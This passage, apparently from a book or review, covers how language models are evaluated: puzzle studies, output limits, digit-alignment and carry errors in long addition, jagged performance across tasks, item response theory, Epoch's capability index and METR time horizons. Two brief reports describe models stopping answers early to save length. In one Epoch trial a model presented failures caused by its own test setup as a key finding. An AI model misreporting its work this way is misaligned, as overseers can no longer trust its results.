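One of the puzzles, River Crossing, had no solution in some of the cases tested. In it, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, yet the study counted these cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that, in general, the puzzle has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people or there are at most $2k-1$ pairs, where $k$ is the boat's capacity. River Crossing results above five pairs therefore don't measure competence.

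Lawsen's other main criticism concerned the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. But Lawsen acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine disks, for which the list of moves needs only about 5,000 tokens. He attributed this to models cutting their answers short, and quoted one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some failures, but a model that stops early still hasn't done what the prompt asked.

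He also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could produce the method, but not that they could carry it out for thousands of moves. The program is also a textbook example, so they may well have seen it in training.

A small error rate at each step could also produce something like a collapse. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $T$ steps right with probability $p^T$. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the accuracy. A model that starts at 90% would fall to 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% over the next five disks, without getting any worse at single moves. A much steeper drop would point to another cause,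 and so does the reduction in written working that Shojaee and colleagues observed.

The number of disks is also a poor measure of difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models (2026)* explains that the length of the solution grows at very different rates from puzzle to puzzle. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, swapping ten red checkers with ten blue ones takes 120, and rearranging ten blocks may take only about ten. But each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas the block puzzle offers many possible moves at every step, and its shortest solution is hard to find even for a computer.

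The study also used small samples of 25 attempts per puzzle size, and no successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 11%. In the Tower of Hanoi, all 25 attempts started from the same position, so they measured how reliably a model solved that one item.

These models are now several generations old, and the points at which their accuracy collapsed don't apply to current models. GPT-5, from later in 2025, already solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks on long inputs when it could reason in writing. Researchers have also measured how frontier models add numbers of up to 100 digits, a simpler test of length than a puzzle.

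### Answers that hit the output limit

Output limits do cause false failures in other tests. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models 150 mathematics problems and 150 multiple-choice science questions, with extended reasoning switched off. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of the 450 Qwen answers and 5 of the 300 DeepSeek answers to the mathematics problems broke off before giving a final answer, but none of the science answers did.

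An ordinary accuracy score counts all 54 unfinished answers as wrong, although nobody knows what the models would have answered. When the researchers raised the limit to 8,192 tokens for DeepSeek, it finished every answer. Of the five that had been cut off before, three were right and two wrong. The researchers didn't repeat the Qwen mathematics test with the higher limit, so its 49 unfinished answers could mean anything from no loss of accuracy to an 11-point loss.

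A tight limit on output length can make a model fail on items that need long solutions, even if its competence is the same at every length. A tester should record why each answer ended, report unfinished answers separately from wrong ones, and rerun the unfinished ones with a higher limit. If the model then succeeds, the limit caused the failure. If a model stops early without reaching the limit, the tester can ask it to continue before deciding that it can't do the task.

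### Choosing lengths

Two lengths are too few to describe how accuracy changes. If a model gets 95% right at 20 digits and 5% at 100, accuracy could have declined gradually or dropped suddenly at 41, and the difference matters to someone who needs 50-digit sums. With 200 items, testing ten at each of 20 lengths will usually locate a sharp drop far better than testing 100 at each of two. The estimate at each length is less precise, since ten correct answers out of ten rule out only failure rates above about 26%, but the tester can then add more items around the point where accuracy changes. Outsiders rarely know the training lengths of a commercial model, so they have to find this point by testing. The lengths should include both odd and even numbers, because Anil and colleagues found alternating results.

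A tester can separate length from difficulty by varying each while holding the other fixed. The tester can add leading zeros to lengthen a sum without making the arithmetic harder, or use longer carry chains to make it harder without adding digits. For example, a test might use five lengths and, at each length, include sums with carry chains of 0, 5 and 10 columns. If accuracy falls with length even when there are no carries, the model probably has trouble with layout or with finding the right digits. If accuracy falls only as the chains grow, carrying is the more likely cause. A test of random long sums would contain too few long chains to reveal this.

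## Arithmetic errors measured in frontier models

With commercial language models, most testers have only questions and answers to go on. Long addition suits this situation well.

In February 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google published a large test of this kind in *AI-rithmetic*. They asked seven systems, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers and write just the answer. Each system got 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, for a total of 10,000 sums. When grading, they ignored commas and accepted a reply if any string of digits in it matched the correct sum, so few of the failures can come from formatting.

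Only one system, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, stayed close to 100% accuracy. The accuracy of the others fell substantially as the numbers got longer, and most were already making errors at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer sums than on shorter ones. Some of this variation is chance, since 100 sums give a standard error of 4 percentage points when the true accuracy is 80%. But GPT-5's ups and downs followed a pattern.

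### Two kinds of mistake

Most of the models' wrong answers look like a mistake in lining up the digits or in carrying, as when someone adds on paper.

A *misalignment error* is the answer one would get by adding the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. Shifting the second number one place to the right changes the sum to 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. They calculated that a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

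In a *close-carry error*, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. The tens in 452 + 341 add up to 9, so a model that carries anyway answers 893 instead of 793. The tens in 452 + 351 add up to 10, so a model that misses the carry answers 703 instead of 803. The researchers counted a close-carry error if the first wrong digit from the left was 1 too high and the column to its right added up to 9, or if the digit was 1 too low and that column added up to 10. A wrong digit chosen at random would meet one of these conditions only about 2% of the time.

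Misalignment and close-carry errors together account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude made mostly close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini made mostly misalignment errors. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long. These labels describe only the answers, and a model could make the same mistakes without using anything like the method people use on paper.

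### Misalignment and three-digit tokens

GPT-5 did significantly better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, likely because of how OpenAI's software splits numbers into tokens. It cuts a long number into three-digit tokens, starting from the left, and puts any leftover digits in a shorter token at the end. For example, a 12-digit number fills four tokens exactly, while a 13-digit number needs a fifth token for its last digit.

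GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also seem to tokenize numbers in groups of three digits. Their misalignment errors rose and fell in the same three-digit pattern, and the most common shift was exactly three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to tokenize each digit separately, usually shifted a number by one place and showed no such pattern. These single-digit models made more misalignment errors overall, so three-digit tokens aren't necessarily worse.

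A tester who tried GPT-5 only on sums of 30, 60 and 90 digits would have overestimated its accuracy on long sums in general, because all three lengths are multiples of three. Testing at 10, 20, 50 and 100 digits would have led to an underestimate, because none of those lengths is a multiple of three. Adding more sums at the same lengths wouldn't have corrected either estimate. Lengths drawn at random would give a fair average, but the pattern would appear only if somebody grouped the results by the remainder when the length is divided by three.

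The study also used only pairs of numbers of equal length. Misalignment might be more common when one number is longer than the other, because their three-digit tokens can then begin and end at different decimal places.

### Carry slips as independent events

Close-carry errors follow a simpler rule, much like the one for repeated moves in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes, it gets a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability

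$$(1-p)^n.$$

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries. If $p$ is 2%, accuracy falls with length like this:

| Digits in each number | Typical number of close carries | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 96% |
| 25 | 5 | 90% |
| 50 | 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 20 | 67% |

To check the rule, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. They chose $p$ to match each model's error rate on these sums, then looked at where the first carry error occurred. If slips are independent, the chance of getting exactly $i$ close carries right and then failing is $p(1-p)^i$, which declines slowly as $i$ grows. The real errors often came close to this pattern, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were less likely than predicted to slip at the last close carry, near the units.

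Random test items work well for detecting errors of this kind, because practically every long sum contains close carries. A hundred random 75-digit sums contain about 1,500 close carries, enough to give a 95% chance of at least one failure even if $p$ is only 0.2%. Accuracy at one length can also be used to predict accuracy at another. If a model gets 74% of these sums right, and all its errors are independent slips, then $p$ is about 2% and the model should get about 67% of 100-digit sums right. The misalignment rate at one length cannot be used this way, because the next length may leave a different number of digits over.

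The single figure $p$ probably averages over cases with different error rates. Wen and colleagues found that carry errors in Qwen3-4B become much more likely as the amount being carried approaches a whole number, and a column total of 9 makes that amount anywhere from 0.9 to just under 1. If frontier models do the same, a column total of 9 followed by an 8 or another 9 is much more likely to produce a carry error than a 9 followed by a 0. Random sums mix these cases in steady proportions, so one value of $p$ is enough to predict accuracy on them, but it would overestimate accuracy on sums in which most columns total 9.

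### Multiplication

Carry slips explain much less about multiplication errors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, with no room to write out working. They tested every possible pair of numbers with one or two digits, and a random sample of longer problems, up to three digits by four.

Overall accuracy ranged from 25% for Llama-3.2-3B to 61% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. It fell as the numbers got longer. Gemma-4-E2B, for example, got 40% right at two digits by two and 0.8% at three by four. Accuracy also fell with the amount of carrying, so products like 40 × 22, which needs no carries, were easier than products like 99 × 55, which needs them in three columns. (At the largest size there were too few products without carries to tell.)

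But the errors didn't cluster around borderline carries. Wen and colleagues' curve fitted the results for Qwen3.5-2B worse than a flat line would have. One possible reason is that carries are much bigger in multiplication. The carry can reach 17 in 99 × 99, but it never exceeds 2 when adding three numbers.

Qwen3.5-2B's errors had a different pattern. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still matched the correct one's parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time. Random guessing would match about 44% of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. For example, the correct answer to 47 × 68 is 3,196, and a model with this error pattern is much more likely to write 3,176 than 3,186. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, which only the largest products reach, most wrong digits were off by one. The wrong answers differed from the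 correct ones by an average of 1.1%, so a rough check of their size would rarely catch them.

Two other Qwen models preserved parity less often, in just under 70% of their wrong tens digits, and Llama and Gemma did so no more often than chance. An error pattern found in one model or operation may therefore not hold for another.

### Sums with written working

Writing out the working should make carrying easier. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from three successive stages of its later training. The model answered 384 sums of two, four and six digits, each with and without working.

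Showing its working raised the final version's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. The changes for the two earlier versions were not statistically significant. These figures include only sums for which the model finished both answers within 2,048 tokens, and the final version did so for 63 of the 128 six-digit sums. Its accuracy on the sums it finished may therefore be a poor estimate of its accuracy on the rest.

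The results for carrying were more surprising. In the small models trained from scratch on addition, long carry chains were the hard cases. In Olmo, sums whose carry ran through every column were the easiest group, with accuracy between 96.8% and 100% across the three versions. The hardest group had digits that seem to call for carrying but don't form a long chain, and accuracy there was only 65.6% to 73.8%. (Both ranges combine answers with and without working.)

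One explanation is that the long chains Dalton constructed were unusually regular. They included 9999 + 1 = 10000, also the only four-digit sum found in a search of the model's published later training data. Another is that long chains need not be borderline. Every column carries in 7,777 + 8,888, but the columns come to 15 or 16, well above 10. Whatever the reason, a tester who used long carry chains as the difficult items would have overestimated Olmo's ability to add.

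An unfamiliar format lowered accuracy more than long chains did. When Dalton asked for the answer with the units digit first, the final version of Olmo was 56.9% accurate, compared with 85.9% for the usual order, though the two tests used different sums. Writing the units digit first had helped the models trained from scratch, but Olmo's training data presumably contained few sums written that way.

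A correct answer also doesn't show that the model followed the method it was asked to use. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave open models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write down every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums and 39% of 35-digit sums right, but only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct working. It must have reached most of those answers in some other way. Yet its scores are close to the 87% and 38% expected from a model that follows the rule and slips independently on 2.7% of columns. The independent-slip formula can therefore fit the scores even when its assumption about how the model adds is wrong.

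### Newer models

Newer models have replaced those in *AI-rithmetic*, and they add far more reliably. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested several of them on 100 sums and 120 products, with 20 problems at each length and reasoning set to high:

| Model | Sums of 10, 30 and 100 digits | Sums of 300 digits | Sums of 1,000 digits | Products of 2 to 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
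| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 120 of 120 |

Nine of Gemini's 13 failures came from running out of tokens. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed, they gave finished answers that looked just like correct ones but had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. A single carry slip would usually change only a digit or two, so the worst errors must have another cause. Open models did less well, and the best of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 199 of the 220 problems right and ran out of tokens on 17 of the 20 longest sums.

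The perfect scores up to 100 digits don't show that the models are reliable at those lengths, because twenty correct answers at one length rule out only failure rates above about 14%. The longer sums allow a rough estimate of the failure rate at shorter lengths. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors on its 40 longest sums, which would contain about 5,000 close carries. If all three were carry slips, $p$ would be about 0.06% and the model would get roughly one 100-digit sum in 80 wrong. At that rate, it would have nearly an 80% chance of getting 20 out of 20, as it did.

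Longer reasoning may account for much of the improvement since February. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, August 2026) tested Gemini 3 with minimal and high reasoning on 44 kinds of basic number task, including fractions and scientific notation. High reasoning raised accuracy on longer inputs from 63.4% to 85.0%, but lowered it on inputs of ordinary length from 92.5% to 86.4% and used 21 times as many tokens. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also did much worse on longer inputs than on ordinary ones, scoring 40.2% and 50.0% on the longer inputs.

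The absolute figures need some caution. In the same study, Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored only 26% on variants of school word problems, although the study reports that frontier models score above 95% on the original problems. Part of that gap may come from how the answers were extracted or graded. The comparison still suggests that testers should treat the reasoning setting as part of what they are testing, because a model that passes with one setting may fail with another.

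### Calculators and complete tests

In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python script, which adds correctly at any length, and got the right answer. Its errors came from sums where it didn't run code or where it miscopied the code's output. These two failures need different remedies, and a score alone can't separate them, so for a model with tools it makes sense to record whether it ran any code and to compare the code's output with the final answer.

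Mohsenvand instead had the model do the arithmetic itself but showed it very little at a time. A small Qwen model reads three cells of a digital worksheet and writes the next digit and carry, and ordinary software then moves it to the next position. The model can receive only 2,446 different views, however long the numbers are, and Mohsenvand tested all of them. He also proved that a model that passes every view will carry out every step correctly for numbers of any length, provided the surrounding software works as intended. The system got all 220 problems right. Before special training, the same model passed only 12 of the views.

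This works because each step depends only on the three cells. In ordinary written reasoning, a step can depend on everything the model has written so far. Mohsenvand proved that, in that case, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length.

A system that does arithmetic perfectly must still work out what to calculate. Mohsenvand trained a conversational version of the system to decide when to use the worksheet. It used the worksheet in 98.9% of the cases that needed it, but set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems.

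## Uneven performance across tasks and occupations

Most people use language models for much more than arithmetic, including writing, planning, design and research. An ordinary job mixes dozens of such tasks, and a model may do one very well and another badly, so a tester has to choose tasks as well as items within each task. Yet models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and some of the best-known measures of AI progress rely on this correlation.

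### The experiment with consultants

The 2023 experiment that introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" tested people working with AI, not AI alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work with no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some of the consultants worked on 18 tasks about developing a new shoe, which the researchers expected GPT-4 to be able to do. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without AI, worked 25.1% faster, and wrote answers that graders rated over 40% better.

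The researchers gave the other consultants a business case they had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to back, and the spreadsheet figures would mislead them unless they also read the interview notes closely. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI.

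Both assignments were ordinary consulting work, and many consultants evidently didn't notice when the model's advice was bad. But a single case, picked because the model would struggle with it, can't show how much of consulting was beyond the model's abilities. The 19-point drop also doesn't measure GPT-4's own failure rate, because it depends partly on how readily people accepted the model's advice.

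### Ability profiles

To compare a model's strengths across tasks, a tester needs a common scale, since 13 out of 15 on a mathematics paper and 41% on a set of visual puzzles aren't comparable. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring each score against human performance. If the model scores $x_i$ on task $i$, and people average $\mu_i$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, the model's standardized score is

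$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

They cap $z_i$ at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't swamp everything else. The list of scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and the standard deviation of that list is its *jaggedness index*. Their worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles:

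| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and its performance is more even because it improved more on the weaker one. Two tasks are too few to measure how jagged either model is, so the example only illustrates the method.

The spread of people's scores affects the index, and this matters more as models improve. A perfect score counts as 2.50 on the mathematics paper but only 1.57 on the puzzles, so a model that got everything right would still appear jagged, with an index of 0.47, entirely because of that spread. The index also reduces each task to a single number, so it can't show a region of failure within a task.

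Choosing the tasks is harder. Morris and colleagues suggest basing the choice on cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, or the economic uses people make of AI. Theories of cognition offer a manageable ten to twenty categories, but nobody has established that a model's score in "memory" predicts anything about office work. Lists of occupational skills describe work more directly but are far longer. The American O*NET database has 232 work activities, and Europe's ESCO has about 14,000 skills. A tester who picks a few dozen of these may miss the ones the model is worst at.

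### Grading models on a research group's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. None of the work was good enough for Epoch to accept without revision.

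The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and produced a chart crammed with too much information. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limits so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. (This is the same mistake that a human tester makes by scoring cut-off answers as wrong.)

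Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important results.

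The complete set of failures is a little less surprising given that Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round. It did so because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that discards tasks once models pass them will always make models look unable to do the job. It can still show which of the remaining tasks they do worst, but not what share of Epoch's work they can do.

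The Remote Labor Index covers more occupations, including architecture, animation and audio work. Human judges compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's, and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Scores like this depend heavily on counting whole projects. If errors are independent, a model that meets each of 20 requirements 95% of the time meets all 20 only 36% of the time.

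These weaknesses are also harder to describe than the errors of older models. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 almost an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks its remaining unevenness no longer consists of simple errors or hallucinations.

### One ability number for each model

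Against all this unevenness stands the fact that models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. The standard tool for analysing such scores is *item response theory*, which researchers developed for school and psychological tests. It lets them compare students who sat different exams. Each test-taker gets one ability number, $a$, and each item one difficulty number, $d$. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

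$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

The chance of a correct answer rises with ability along an S-shaped curve. A test-taker with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 2, an 88% chance on one of difficulty 0, and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 4. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once by finding the values that best fit the recorded answers. More elaborate versions also give each item a slope, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

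*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, and Epoch uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula: the expected score of a model with capability $C$ on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ and slope $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

Epoch AI fixes the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI and another benchmark, WeirdML, have the same difficulty on this scale, about 145, but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. Epoch also publishes the fitted curves, so anyone can convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark.

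The index would be useless if a model's ability varied wildly from one subject to the next, and at this level it doesn't. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated separate indexes for the two subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, with 166 overall. Six points are small next to the 36 that separate it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They aren't negligible, because on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI they are the difference between 50% and about 78%. Fable 5.1 had a lower overall score, 164, but beat Astra in software engineering with 167. (Small gaps in the overall index deserve little weight. *The Epoch Brief* gives Fable 5.1 a score of 166, which is as big a change as the gap between the two models.)

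The common factor partly reflects progress over time. The data combine old and new models, and each generation was trained better in nearly everything, so almost any two skills will rise together. The factor is less useful for comparing models released at the same time. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the ECI in November but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

### Why a common factor doesn't rule out failure regions

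The common factor describes differences between models, whereas patchy competence is variation in one model's performance across inputs. Either can be large without affecting the other.

Suppose the scores of a large group of models have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, all because of general ability. Suppose each model also has its own failure region, made up of 0 to 1% of the test items, on which it always fails. These regions lower the scores by half a point on average. Because the losses are so similar, they account for only about 0.04% of the variation between models. General ability still accounts for the rest, even though every model has a class of items on which it never succeeds. If all the regions were the same size, they would add no variation.

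Charton's divisor models can be clearly ranked by accuracy, but the number base of a model's inputs determines which divisors it fails on.

The ECI can't detect such regions because it uses only each model's overall score on each benchmark. Epoch also caps scores at 99.9% before fitting the curves, so a model that fails one item in a thousand gets the same score as one that fails one in a million.

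### Shortened and adaptive benchmarks

Item response theory can also make tests much shorter. In the simplest version of the theory, an item that a model has a chance $p$ of answering correctly provides $p(1-p)$ units of information about the model's ability. That is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%, so one well-matched item provides about as much information as five easy ones. An *adaptive* test re-estimates the model's ability after each answer and chooses the next item to match. A shortened benchmark instead uses a fixed set of informative items, which its designers choose by looking at how earlier models answered. tinyBenchmarks can use 100 such items to estimate a model's score on the 14,000 questions of MMLU to within about two percentage points.

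The savings depend on the assumption that items have the same order of difficulty for every model. On a benchmark that is half history and half geometry, model A might get 90% of the history questions and 50% of the geometry questions, and model B the reverse, so both would score 70% overall. If the earlier models resembled A, the designers would find the history questions too easy to be informative and would choose mostly geometry. On a short test of geometry alone, B would score 90% and A 50%, although they are equally good on the full benchmark.

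Patchy competence violates the assumption more thoroughly. By any ordinary measure, a 15-puzzle board one move from solved is the easiest possible. After Bhatia's model solved a few scrambled boards, an adaptive test would move on to harder ones. It would estimate the model's chance of solving the one-move board at close to 100% and never include that board, so it would miss any failure there.

The theory also treats answers as independent once ability is known. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each of ten items correctly, the chance that it fails all ten should be about one in ten trillion, but a model whose failure region contains all ten will routinely fail them all. Evaluators with answers to every item can look for failures that are nearly impossible under the fitted curve, but a shortened test leaves out most of those answers, either because they are discarded or because they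 are never collected.

Even for ranking models, the shortest tests are less reliable than early results suggested. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* found in 2025 that no method of choosing 10 questions could consistently rank models 3.5 percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Telling similar models apart often took as many as 250 questions, and with that many, choosing questions at random worked about as well as the other methods. In a comparison of only 8-billion-parameter models using 25 questions, more than half of the pairwise rankings were unlikely to match those from the full benchmark. This makes sense because models of the same size differ less in general ability, so their individual strengths account for more of the difference between them.

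### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. For each model it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human working time. The model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the horizon, the curve is

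$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}},$$

where $\beta$ is the slope. This is item response theory with difficulty read off a stopwatch instead of estimated from the models' answers.

Using human time to stand in for difficulty gives time horizons a unit that everybody understands, but human time and difficulty for AI don't match perfectly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the relationship between them to be nonlinear. He used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rises steadily elsewhere. A jump in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The nonlinear model also predicted held-out results better.

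Horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its pool of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The human times are another source of error, because some tasks have few successful human attempts or none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post that reanalyses METR's data, finds that including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

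Models are also becoming harder to measure as they improve, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones and others are more open-ended. Timing people on very long tasks is expensive, so the lengths of these tasks are estimates. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so somebody has to judge the results. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

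A horizon also does little to predict success on any particular task if the curve is shallow. OpenAI examined its own use of coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). The main result, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure must be about 12 minutes.

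His comparison combines different kinds of task, and he acknowledges that the ECI may not be the right basis and that some real tasks may be impossible. But if success falls from 80% at 12 minutes to 46% at about three hours, as in the two OpenAI figures, a curve through both points puts it at only 90% for three-minute tasks. Agents would fail one in ten of these short tasks and still finish nearly half of the long ones, so something other than length must account for most of the difference between the tasks they finish and the tasks they don't.

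### When one score misleads a buyer

Organizations often choose an AI system by its benchmark score, although each has its own mix of work. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models the consequences. He shows that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when the organization's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst. For a benchmark that gives $K$ categories equal weight, the earlier formulas for reweighting a score turn this into

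$$\theta_{\text{use}}-\theta_{\text{benchmark}} = K\,\mathrm{Cov}(q_k,\theta_k),$$

where $q_k$ is the share of the organization's work in category $k$ and $\theta_k$ is the failure rate there. The covariance is positive when heavily used categories have high failure rates.

Suppose an AI system fails on 2% of drafting tasks, 3% of summaries and 25% of citation checks. A benchmark that weights the three equally gives a failure rate of 10%. The rate would be 4.5% for a law firm whose work is 70% drafting, 20% summaries and 10% citation checks, and 18.3% for a firm that does 10% drafting, 20% summaries and 70% citation checks. If the developer then halves the failures in citation checking, the failure rate falls by about 4 percentage points on the benchmark, 1.25 at the first firm and 8.75 at the second. Neither firm can work out its own results from the benchmark score alone, so Gans wants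 providers to report performance by category and let buyers apply their own weights.

He derives several decisions from the same model, including when to adopt a system, where to spend money on reliability and when to check its output. An organization can also benefit from auditing its own mix of tasks first, since the weights are useless if they are guesses.

Categories are less useful the more a model's performance varies within them. If two firms both do "citation checks", one on recent cases and the other on nineteenth-century ones, the model's failure rate will differ between them. Morris and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing the performance profile from benchmarks with the one that users experience. A large difference could mean that users don't know how to get the best from the model, or that the benchmark leaves out part of what they do.

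### Competing explanations

One explanation for jaggedness is that developers train models hardest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it requires a quick way to recognize success. A program can test whether code works, but not whether a research direction was a good choice. This explanation fits the pattern at Epoch and in METR's update. If it is right, ordinary benchmarks will tend to miss the tasks models are weak at, because benchmark designers also prefer answers that a computer can grade. Naam sees a selection bias in AI benchmarks for this reason.

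Gaps in the training data are another possible cause. Writing in The Yale Review, Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. All of these problems were checkable, so the difference must come from what the model had already seen. August's jigsaw puzzles may be a similar case. A computer can instantly check a finished jigsaw and could generate millions of puzzles for practice, so the models most likely failed because nobody had trained them on jigsaws.

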